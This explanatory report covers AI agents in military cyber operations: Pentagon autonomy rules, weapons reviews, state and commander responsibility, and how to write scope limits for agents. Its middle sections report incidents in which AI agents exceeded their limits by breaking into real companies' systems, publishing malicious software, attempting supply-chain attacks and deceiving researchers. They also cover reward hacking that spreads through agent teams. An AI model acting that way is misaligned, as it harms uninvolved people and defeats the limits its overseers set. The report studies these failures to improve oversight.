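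In October Eubank added that so far none of the agents had strayed, as Lawrence reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the agents trained in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then worked inside the Army's own network while people checked what they did. An agent that strays there is still on an Army system, but one pursuing a ransomware gang could reach a stranger's machine in one step.

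Eubank plans to loosen the limits gradually. A governance board inside the command watches agents perform routine tasks and decides which agents may work unsupervised, according to Ceder's *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (2026). In October, all work still had a human in the loop. But Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Checking every step loses much of that speed, so the board will be under some pressure to approve unsupervised work. Its criteria do not appear to be public.

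Cyber Command, which directs operations across all the services, requested $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million for 2027, according to Matishak's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (2026). The command said it needed the money to process data, spot malicious activity and respond faster than people can. Those uses sound largely defensive, so the figures are a poor measure of spending on attack. One official told Matishak that everyone in the command was doing their own "home brew" thing. That would make it hard to hold all the projects to one set of rules.

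### The directive that leaves out cyberspace

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) governs weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities," and the 2012 version had a similar exclusion. For the weapons it covers, designers must allow commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Three senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development begins, and three must approve them again before forces receive them. A weapon that can't complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request more instructions. This last rule would also suit an AI agent that had strayed into a hosting company's network.

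A team that uses a cyber agent still needs an authorization, rules of engagement and a lawful target. But because of the exclusion, the directive doesn't require a senior official to examine the agent itself before someone proposes an operation with it.

The exclusion may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no update appears to have been published by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon has to notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of any change, so some lawmakers may know more. The White House also ordered a classified annex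 to NSPM-11, which could contain rules for cyber agents that nobody outside the government will see.

Even if the Pentagon deleted the exclusion, some cyber agents might still not need the senior review, because the directive's categories depend on who selects the target. If a commander sends an agent to disable one named server, a person has selected the target. The agent would then arguably count as semi-autonomous, and so need no senior review, even if it freely chose which machines to go through on the way. Lawyers might also try to fit a cyber agent into another exemption, which covers some autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. To cover agents that choose their own route, the Pentagon would have to add rules about the route as well as the target.

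Moving targets are a problem even for drones. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one, or whether the commander would answer for what happened next. A gang that changes rented servers every few days creates the same problem with each change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more AI under the directive but would not by itself remove the exclusion for cyberspace.

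Congress may add its own rules through the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the Senate committee's version, which would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses seem especially worth recording for cyber agents. An agent that tries and fails to log in to a stranger's console does no harm, but reviewers can learn a good deal from the attempt about what the agent will do next time.

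The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would make the directive cover mission planning as well as weapons, which an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change." A draft from the House Armed Services Committee also includes a program for reporting AI incidents. Published summaries of the two bills do not make clear whether either would cover cyber agents. If the final text only writes the existing reviews into law, the Pentagon could argue that the existing exclusion still applies.

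### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty, but it requires legal reviews of weapons as a matter of policy, and in 2011 the Air Force explicitly extended its own reviews to cyber capabilities. Rule 110 of the Tallinn Manual also covers weapons reviews. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) notes that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. States rarely publish reviews of any weapon, so the lack of a public review is weak evidence that none has taken place.

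A reviewer mainly asks whether forces can aim a weapon at a lawful target and limit its effects. Reviewers could have tested Stuxnet's check for centrifuge equipment, but they can only observe an agent in a sample of test networks, and it may behave differently elsewhere. They may also approve a general-purpose agent too easily because it can be used lawfully, as a rifle can, even though the agent, unlike a rifle, can choose its targets. An agent meant only for spying may not count as a weapon, even though an agent that can copy files can usually delete them.

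Agents also change after the review. The directive requires a new senior review if a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Here is how that test might work if it applied to cyber agents:

| Change to the agent | Why it matters | Would it require a new senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer replaces the underlying model | The agent may respond differently to the same instructions | Probably, if the new model behaves very differently |
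| Engineers give it a new tool, such as a password cracker | It can enter machines that it could not enter before | Possibly |
| Operators rewrite its instructions | It may pursue a different goal | Only if the mission or targets change substantially |
| It keeps notes from earlier operations | It may reuse a method that nobody reviewed | Unclear |
| It meets an unfamiliar kind of network | It may improvise a new method | Only if the network is outside the approved environment |

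The last two changes can happen during an operation, when no review board is meeting. The rule on testing is stricter. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weapon covered by the directive must be retested after any change to its operating state, such as one caused by machine learning. Eubank's agents are corrected and retrained when they make mistakes, so under this rule the command might have to retest them every few days. It could run a fixed set of tests automatically after every change, and go back to the lawyers when the results shift or the agent gets new tools.

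Officials should at least know when a new model arrives, because NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. But the White House also ordered agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors, so new models could arrive often. Task Force Lexington has avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost, which probably gives the Army more control over when its agents change.

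### Does autonomy change the law?

Legal scholars disagree about whether autonomy creates new problems or makes old ones harder. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2019), Rain Liivoja, Maarja Naagel and Ann Väljataga treat a system as autonomous if it can perform a task without real-time interaction with a human operator. Stuxnet and much ordinary malware meet this definition. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn Manual, found in a 2020 article that autonomy itself raises few legal questions under the rules on sovereignty and intervention. Most of the difficulty comes from states' existing disputes about those rules. This seems right for sovereignty, because if France regards any break-in as a violation, it doesn't matter whether a soldier or an AI agent carried it out.

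The answer is less clear for rules that depend on intention, as the ban on intervention does in Germany's view. Suppose an agent pursuing the ransomware gang shuts down a server that turns out to belong to an election office. Nobody was trying to coerce anyone, so on the German view this is probably not an intervention, though it might have been if a human operator had recognized the server and shut it down anyway. A state could therefore benefit from choosing not to know what its agents are doing.

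Nayak and colleagues are more critical of existing law, calling it structurally inadequate for operations that AI initiates. They propose scoring each system from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands it (25 percent of the total), can predict it (25 percent) and can override it (30 percent), whether the state has time to intervene (10 percent), and how well the state can audit the system afterwards (10 percent). The passing mark is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is civilian and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm.

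With R set at 15, the passing mark is 0.875 when π is 0.85, and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. Stuxnet scores 0.44. Nayak and colleagues chose the weights and the ratio for illustration, and no court has adopted such a ratio. They also acknowledge a flaw in adding up the scores, because a system with 0.60 for override and perfect marks on everything else would total 0.88 and pass. They therefore want a separate check on each item. With those checks in place, the total adds little, and the five questions alone would make a decent checklist for an official deciding whether to approve an agent.

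Another disagreement is about when a person has to exercise judgment. According to Nayak and colleagues, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes look for deliberate human judgment over each engagement. Merel Ekelhof finds that militaries spread control across the whole targeting process, from setting objectives to assessing results. Ekelhof's account fits the joint targeting cycle better, since no single person in it decides everything. But early control matters only if it still limits the agent later, and a target folder that omits the route to the target doesn't limit which route the agent takes.

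Ashley Deeks of the University of Virginia is more concerned with oversight. In 2019, Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray considered how states might use machine learning in decisions about force, including automatic responses to cyberattacks. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks argues that secrecy already hides national security decisions from the public, and that AI adds systems whose workings even officials may not understand. This is compatible with Schmitt's view, because a rule can be clear even if nobody can find out whether an agent broke it. Canada's reviewers could criticize vague authorizations because they could read them, but they would have a harder time explaining why an agent took one route and not another.

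### When an agent exceeds its orders

Suppose a military agent enters the hosting company's console in France, against its instructions, and deletes a clinic's appointment records along with the gang's website. Holding the state responsible is fairly easy. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own. Article 7 extends this to an organ that exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, so a government cannot escape responsibility by showing that a soldier ignored orders.

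Lawyers probably do not need to settle whether Article 7 describes an agent, which is not a soldier, because the army's launch of the agent was its own conduct, much as launching a missile that veers off course would be. Nayak and colleagues reach the same conclusion from Article 4. France would still have to prove who was behind the operation and that it broke a rule, which is usually harder. The other state might plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to comply. But that defense fails if the state assumed the risk, and a government that launches an agent for its ability to improvise should expect it to take unplanned actions.

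A treaty clause drafted by Nayak and colleagues could weaken this position. Under the clause, a state could avoid responsibility if it showed that its system had scored above the passing mark and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. An agent's disobedience would then help to excuse the state, although a soldier's does not. The clinic loses its records either way, and it had no say in how well the army tested its software.

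The commander is harder to hold responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. An agent cannot commit a crime in the legal sense, so the doctrine does not cover its actions. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander personally committed a crime, such as launching the agent knowing that it would probably attack civilians. Carelessness is usually not enough for a war crime, but American military law does punish negligent dereliction of duty, which might cover a commander who never read the agent's test results. A commander who read them and followed every procedure would probably face no legal consequences.

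Official statements give commanders little guidance in advance on how much testing or supervision of AI is enough. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. NATO requires "clear human responsibility," and Britain requires appropriate human oversight, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. These statements establish only who will answer afterwards. The White House also made commanders accountable in NSPM-11, but that sentence covers Americans' privacy and civil liberties, so it would not protect a clinic in France.

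NSPM-11 also leaves accountability for AI inside the chain of command and gives outside regulators no role, as Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains. The people who approved the agent may therefore also judge whether a commander was careless.

If a contractor ran the agent, France would have a harder case against the state. Article 7 covers state organs and bodies that exercise governmental authority, but not private parties who merely act on a state's instructions. Under Article 8, private parties' conduct counts as the state's if the state directed or controlled it. The International Court of Justice held in its Nicaragua judgment that financing a group, equipping it and even selecting its targets were not enough to establish control. France could argue that the contractor was exercising governmental authority, or point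 to the "complete oversight and control" that the White House promised over companies in its August 2026 program.

The clinic could also sue the contractor in an American court. Under the Supreme Court's Fluor decision, the contractor probably wouldn't share the government's immunity, because going beyond the approved scope is almost by definition unauthorized. In the worst case for the contractor, the government denies responsibility because the agent exceeded its instructions, and the contractor loses its immunity for the same reason. The contractor might try to blame the model's developer. But Liang reports that in January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, so the developer could fairly reply that it had little say over how the military used its model.

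### Rules for a system that nobody can punish

Soldiers obey orders partly because a court-martial can send them to prison. An AI agent has no career or freedom to lose. According to DefenseScoop, Eubank told a conference audience that agents that make a mistake "get taught the way to do it" and retrain. This is closer to repairing equipment than to discipline. Retraining could work better than punishment in one respect, because engineers can install a correction in every copy of an agent, while imprisoning one soldier only warns the others. But the copies also share the same faults, which nobody can correct until someone notices them.

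Soldiers follow rules largely because of training, habit and loyalty to their unit. Fear of punishment also matters, but it is probably not the main reason on an ordinary day. Developers can train an AI agent to respect limits too, so rules could influence it even though nobody can punish it. Experiments can test whether that training holds when a limit stands between the agent and its goal.

Legal systems have long dealt with dangerous things that can't be punished, such as dogs and dams, by putting duties on the people in charge of them. The same approach could work for AI agents if the duties concern things a commander can do. A military could punish a commander for skipping tests, ignoring warnings or leaving an agent to run unwatched. Punishing commanders for every surprising thing an agent does would be a mistake, because they would soon learn to report fewer surprises.

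The clinic should not have to wait for the outcome of such a case. Rebecca Crootof has argued that states should be liable for the harm autonomous weapons cause, under what she calls "war torts," because often no individual acted with the intent that a crime requires. Nayak and colleagues agree that this intent is often missing. If the state pays whether or not anyone was at fault, it has a reason to build better agents, and investigators can consider the commander's conduct separately.

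Investigators would need a reliable record of what the agent did and what its operators could see at the time. An Army solicitation for agents that defend its networks requires them to keep a "complete and automated audit trail" of every action, according to DefenseScoop. An offensive agent needs such a record even more, because the owners of the machines it passes through may never learn it was there.

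## Do AI agents stay within the scope they are given?

An agent that can't break into a network has little chance to exceed its scope there, and until recently few agents could break into a hardened network. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. It reported that these two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network's builders had planted no way in, so the models had to find one through original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

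AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous activity, and nobody was defending the network. A military would probably switch off the safeguards too, but a real target might have defenders. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. In its earlier simulated networks, AISI had arranged the flaws in a sequence, so its staff knew roughly where a successful agent would go. In this test they did not know, much like an official who approves a real operation.

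Agents still fail often on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model succeeded 63 percent of the time on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, but solved none in the top category. These results measure skill. The evidence on whether such agents stay within the scope their operators set is more mixed.

### Scope in a penetration test

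In a penetration test, an organization pays people to break into its own systems and report the flaws they find. This is the closest civilian practice to a mandate, except that the owner of the systems consents. The client and the testers normally agree in writing which systems are in scope, which systems and methods are forbidden, and whom to call if something goes wrong.

Traditional testing tools mostly stay in scope because an operator configures them and gives them targets. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) argues that this arrangement does not hold for AI agents. The client therefore has to instruct the agent more as it would instruct a human tester.

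Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tried this on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws, and set several AI agents the same task. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, uses a supervising model that hands out work to helper agents. Its better configuration found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall. (Two of the other agents stayed in scope by refusing the task altogether.)

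The scope was a list of twelve network address ranges. ARTEMIS's instructions included this list and prohibited accessing or testing any other address. ARTEMIS also received a password, which it was allowed to use only on listed machines, and it was forbidden to trigger exploits that would disrupt normal use. The instructions were vaguer about high-volume techniques, which they permitted "within reason."

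The researchers used other safeguards besides the instructions. One part of ARTEMIS wrote new directions for each helper, partly to keep it in scope, and another rejected findings about systems outside the list. A researcher watched every session while someone from the university's IT department watched the network. They could kill the agent's process, shut down its machine or cut its connection. They saw no agent or human leave the scope.

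This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. ARTEMIS ran only twice, for 16 hours each time, with models much weaker than today's. Every professional found at least one critical flaw inside the scope, so an agent had little reason to look elsewhere. The IT staff also knew about the test and approved some actions they would normally have blocked.

The professionals' instructions told them to pause and ask permission if an action seemed likely to do more harm than good, and gave them a university contact. The agent's published prompt does not mention the option of asking anyone, though the people watching the agent could step in.

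Applying even this simple scope took some common sense. Lin and colleagues defined out-of-scope activity as interaction with any system not on the list, including those belonging to outside vendors and cloud providers. Read literally, this definition would forbid web searches, which ARTEMIS used to look up known flaws. Rightly, nobody seems to have counted these searches as a breach.

Amazon began selling an AI penetration-testing service in March 2026, according to Happe and colleagues. Logs from such services would be better evidence of whether agents stay in scope than two runs on one network, but clients have little reason to publish logs that reveal their own security weaknesses.

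### Intrusions into the wrong systems

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and AISI both disclosed that agents had acted against real third parties during tests. Anthropic found four incidents involving seven runs. All occurred during "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent attacks a practice target to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

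AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test of seven models on two simulated networks, with 122 runs in all. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions.

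| Agent | What went wrong with the exercise | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic, four runs) | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded the company's user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | The agent reached the real internet and called it a simulation | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database |
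| Internal research model (Anthropic) | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into neighboring machines, then stopped when it recognized a real company |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | The agent accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took over a stranger's machine and read someone's personal information |
| Claude Mythos 5 (AISI) | Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the scope | Tried to get malicious code into a public software project, whose maintainer refused it |

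Such incidents seem to be rare across all of Anthropic's testing and training. The company searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no others as severe. But in most of those records the model probably had no opportunity to attack a stranger, so four in 481 million is a misleadingly low rate. AISI's figure for Mythos 5, about one run in five, is more informative about hacking with open internet access, although it comes from a single test.

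An agent may leave its scope because it doesn't know the limit, gets a fact wrong, or knows the limit and exceeds it anyway. These causes call for different remedies, so they are worth trying to separate, even if some incidents involve more than one.

### When nobody stated the limit

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. AISI's agents had internet access, but AISI had not "explicitly told" them what they were prohibited from doing with it, according to a passage from its technical report quoted by Out-Law. AISI said it had not seemed clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

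The Opus 4.7 case suggests that explicit prohibitions are necessary to keep an agent within scope. The model wrote in its reasoning that the website was real, but treated it as part of the exercise because it could reach the site and the name matched. Anthropic's researchers later replayed the run many times from key moments, changing what the model saw in some of the replays. With nothing changed, the model kept engaging with the real site in about 69 percent of replays. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to about 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read the site. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero.

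So a plain statement of the limit can work very well. The model could also work out the limit when prompted. When the researchers asked who had authorized the attack, and whether that authorization covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had no permission. Unprompted, it questioned ownership or authorization in only 1.5 percent of the replays. A human tester who found a company's live customer records would ideally call the client.

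### When the agent got a fact wrong

Anthropic's internal research model made a different kind of mistake. After its target disappeared, it tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then mistook the machines next to its old target for other competitors' practice targets. An instruction to attack only machines in the exercise might not have stopped it, because it thought these machines were part of the exercise.

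Agents also misread much simpler evidence. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a system with default passwords, when the system had sent it back to the login page. This mistake produces a false alarm in a penetration test report, but an agent that makes a similar mistake about who owns a machine could break into the wrong one.

The research model's error came partly from a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that let it continue. When Anthropic showed the same observations to a fresh copy of the model, one at a time, the copy classified 66 percent of them as signs of the real internet, compared with only 31 percent for the original. The original eventually recognized a real company and stopped, but this may have been luck, because in replays from that moment it backed off within ten steps only 5.5 percent of the time.

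It helped far more to tell the model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. It then quit in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the researchers replayed a later point, where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. The early Opus 4.6 version had no working command for giving up. It tried to give up eight times before the session ended, and broke into a stranger's machine along the way. These two cases suggest that any agent's instructions should include a working command for giving up, which is easy to add.

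### When the agent knew and went on

The most worrying evidence comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed the model's runs from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since, even though the reminder was still in its context, word for word. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents.

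This is hard to explain as ignorance of the limit, but it could still involve a mistake about the facts, since Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. To test this, the researchers replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unmistakable message that the machine was live on the public internet made it abandon its plan to publish the software.

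Nobody can be sure whether the models knew their targets were real. Anthropic first reported that its models had apparently believed they were in a simulation, then withdrew the claim because it relied too heavily on what the models had written. Its tools for examining the models' internal workings gave only weak hints of doubts they hadn't stated. AISI's technical report is similarly careful, describing the agents' activity as directed at "what were, in practice, real people and organisations" (quoted in Willison, 2026). For an official writing a mandate, it may not matter much whether an agent ignores a limit or persuades itself that the limit doesn't apply, because clearer instructions won't be enough in either case.

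Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in simulated exercises that Anthropic built so that the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Anthropic ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary exercise would produce, because the program running the test was designed to provoke misbehavior. The models also did harm only when they had concluded, correctly, that something about the situation was fake.

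Flawed training may partly explain why agents exceed their scope. Anthropic ran a simplified simulation of an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. None of the eight production Claude models it tested repeated the attack, but a version that researchers deliberately trained in conditions that encouraged cheating did so in 38 percent of runs.

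Published results are mixed on whether GPT-6 Astra stays within scope better than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (early September 2026) reports that it does so better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Later that month, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings could be right, since a model can behave better in everyday coding and still carry out these attacks more often. AISI's simulations seem more relevant to offensive operations.

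OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) also reports that it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. Outsiders can't tell from these reports whether the model misunderstood its limits or ignored them, and the same is true of an OpenAI research model that gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

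### Teams of agents

Many hacking agents work in teams, and bad behavior can spread between teammates. ARTEMIS ran as many as eight helpers at once. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

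These percentages can't be applied directly to hacking teams, because cheating on a task isn't the same as breaking into the wrong computer. But both involve breaking a rule to get a result, and something similar has happened outside an experiment. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. According to AISI, later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. If one member of a military team entered a hosting company's console and got what it needed, the others might treat the console as within scope.

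### What may differ in classified operations

The public evidence can't establish how often a military or intelligence service's AI agent would go outside its scope. Such an agent may use a different model, and its mandate should at least name a target more clearly than Anthropic's exercises did. It may also have people checking its work, as the US Army's agents do for now.

In one respect, an agent could find it harder to stay within scope in a real operation. Several of the models in these tests stopped, or usually stopped, once they accepted that their target was real. An agent pursuing the ransomware gang would know from the start that the network was real and the attack authorized, so discovering a real company's server would be no reason to stop. The agent would have to notice that the server was outside the authorization, and Opus 4.7 almost never considered that unprompted.

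Secrecy also makes failures harder to count. If a classified agent entered the wrong machine, its operators might be the only people able to notice, and they could miss it too. Anthropic had its models' full records and was looking for intrusions, but its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the fourth incident.

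## Why is it hard to write limits for an agent that chooses its own route?

Several of the agents that attacked strangers' systems had no instructions about where their scope ended, so clearer instructions would help. But these are hard to write when the agent works out its route after the official has signed the authorization.

A mandate is in effect a test that the agent has to apply to each action in context. A command that deletes a gang's file on a rented server on Monday may delete a stranger's file on Friday if someone else is renting the server by then. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) therefore treats security as dependent on both the action and its context, including who authorized the action, for what purpose and in what circumstances. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) rejects the ideal solution, a separate expert-written policy for every situation, as impractical.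 The drafter therefore has to write one test that also works on machines nobody has found yet.

### Four mandates for one depot

Suppose two countries are at war, and one sends an agent to disable the server that schedules trucks at the other's supply depot. An army unit, Unit X, runs the depot. The attacking commander could write the agent's limits in any of four forms:

- A list of permitted machines: enter or change only the machines at these six network addresses.
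- A property: enter or change any system that Unit X runs.
- A ceiling on effects: do not interrupt any civilian service for more than ten minutes.
- A statement of purpose: keep trucks from leaving the depot for 48 hours, and do only what this requires.

The law of war, including the rule on proportionality, applies whichever form the commander chooses.

The agent then finds that the scheduling server is a virtual machine on a commercial cloud host that also runs servers for thirty other customers. A contractor who maintains the scheduling software keeps the password on a personal laptop, along with passwords for several other clients. The depot shares a local network with a hospital, which orders its oxygen through the scheduling server. Unit X's technicians look after the network for both.

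| Form of mandate | Shared cloud host | Contractor's laptop | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Forbids entry | Forbids entry, even if it is the only way in | Forbids entry, but permits disabling the server that orders its oxygen |
| Property | Unclear, because a company runs the host and Unit X runs one server on it | Unclear, because the contractor owns it but Unit X may manage its settings | Arguably permits entry, because Unit X's technicians run the network |
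| Ceiling on effects | Permits pausing all thirty customers' servers for nine minutes | Permits copying everything on it | Forbids cutting off its oxygen orders, if the agent foresees this |
| Purpose | Permits entry if the agent needs it to stop the server | Permits entry if the agent needs the password | Unclear, because the oxygen leaves the depot by truck |

The list makes clear which machines the agent may enter. But if the unlisted laptop is the only way in, the operation fails, and the commander could have listed it only if they had known about it. Even the Dutch rule that lets intelligence services add a target's replacement servers would probably not cover a contractor's laptop. A list can also permit too much. This one does not limit effects, so the agent could disable the scheduling server for a month. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a system for controlling AI agents, similarly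 argues that an allowlist permits more than the task needs because it can't refer to circumstances that change while the agent works.

A limit that covers any machine Unit X runs has the great advantage of including machines that nobody has found yet. But the word "runs" may cover more than the drafter intended. The drafter was presumably thinking of computers that help send out trucks, but Unit X's technicians also run the hospital's network. The agent also has to find out who runs each machine, and it chooses where to look. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that an agent gains some power over a decision by choosing which sources to consult. An agent that finds Unit X's name on a laptop's login screen may reach a different answer from one that finds the contractor's receipt.

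Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how much a vague target matters. They gave agents 69 kinds of routine software maintenance task, each in 32 wordings, while keeping the correct action the same. In the runs where the agents acted, they did exactly the right thing 67.9 percent of the time when the instruction named one target, but only 8.6 percent of the time when the description fit several objects. Vagueness about the action mattered less. The models were small or are now dated, and the researchers made the wording vague on purpose, so a carefully drafted description of a target should work better. Still, an agent faces a similar problem when it finds four machines it could plausibly attribute to Unit X.

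The ceiling on effects does not restrict the route. The agent could copy the files of the contractor's other clients, because copying would not stop anything from working. It could also pause all thirty customers' servers for nine minutes, even if one customer dispatches ambulances. To protect the hospital, the agent would have to find out that the oxygen orders go through the scheduling server and estimate how long the hospital's supply would last.

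Agents may also give too little weight to harm. Ji and colleagues signaled in some of their wordings that a mistake would spread through a shared or live system. The agents acted almost as often with this signal (64.0 percent of runs) as without it (65.5 percent), and were no more accurate. They also exceeded their scope most often on shared systems that control many others, in 60 to 77 percent of runs, compared with at most 38 percent elsewhere. The cloud host's management software is a shared system of this kind.

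The statement of purpose applies to every situation but leaves the most undecided. It permits the host and the laptop if the agent decides it needs them. It also clearly requires the agent to stop every truck, including the one carrying oxygen, which the commander probably did not intend.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) found that models often disagree about how to apply broad principles. The researchers asked five models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. A rule requiring "caution and conservative judgment" was among the five most disputed, so agents built on different models may disagree about what an instruction to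 be careful requires.

The models also tended to read rules broadly, which makes an agent more cautious when the rule is a prohibition but less cautious when it is a permission such as "do what this requires." Telling the models how to interpret a rule generally reduced disagreement, so a commander could add an instruction to read permissions narrowly. The models tested were fairly small and were judging conversations rather than hacking, and newer ones may agree more.

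A sensible commander would combine the forms by using different tests for different steps. If every action had to pass all four tests, the agent could enter only the systems on the list, and the operation would stall at the laptop. Instead, the agent might be allowed to enter any system that Unit X runs except medical ones, but to disable only the scheduling server, and be required to stop if a civilian service fails. These limits handle the hospital's own machines fairly well, but they leave it unclear whether the agent may enter the laptop, and the operation would still cut off the oxygen orders unless somebody thinks of them.

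### Settling the limits before or after

Legal scholars have long studied a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more effort to write, and standards take more effort each time someone applies them, so a rule makes more sense when the same situation comes up often.

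The list of machines is a rule, and the statement of purpose is close to a standard. An agent makes many decisions, which favors rules. But many of its situations come up only once, and writing a rule for each would waste effort even if the drafter could foresee them. An AI agent can also apply a standard with little effort, since it doesn't have to consult a lawyer. The greater difficulty is that reviewers decide what a standard requires only after the act. If a reviewer decides next month that the oxygen orders were off limits, that may improve the next mandate, but it will be too late for the hospital that needed the oxygen this week.

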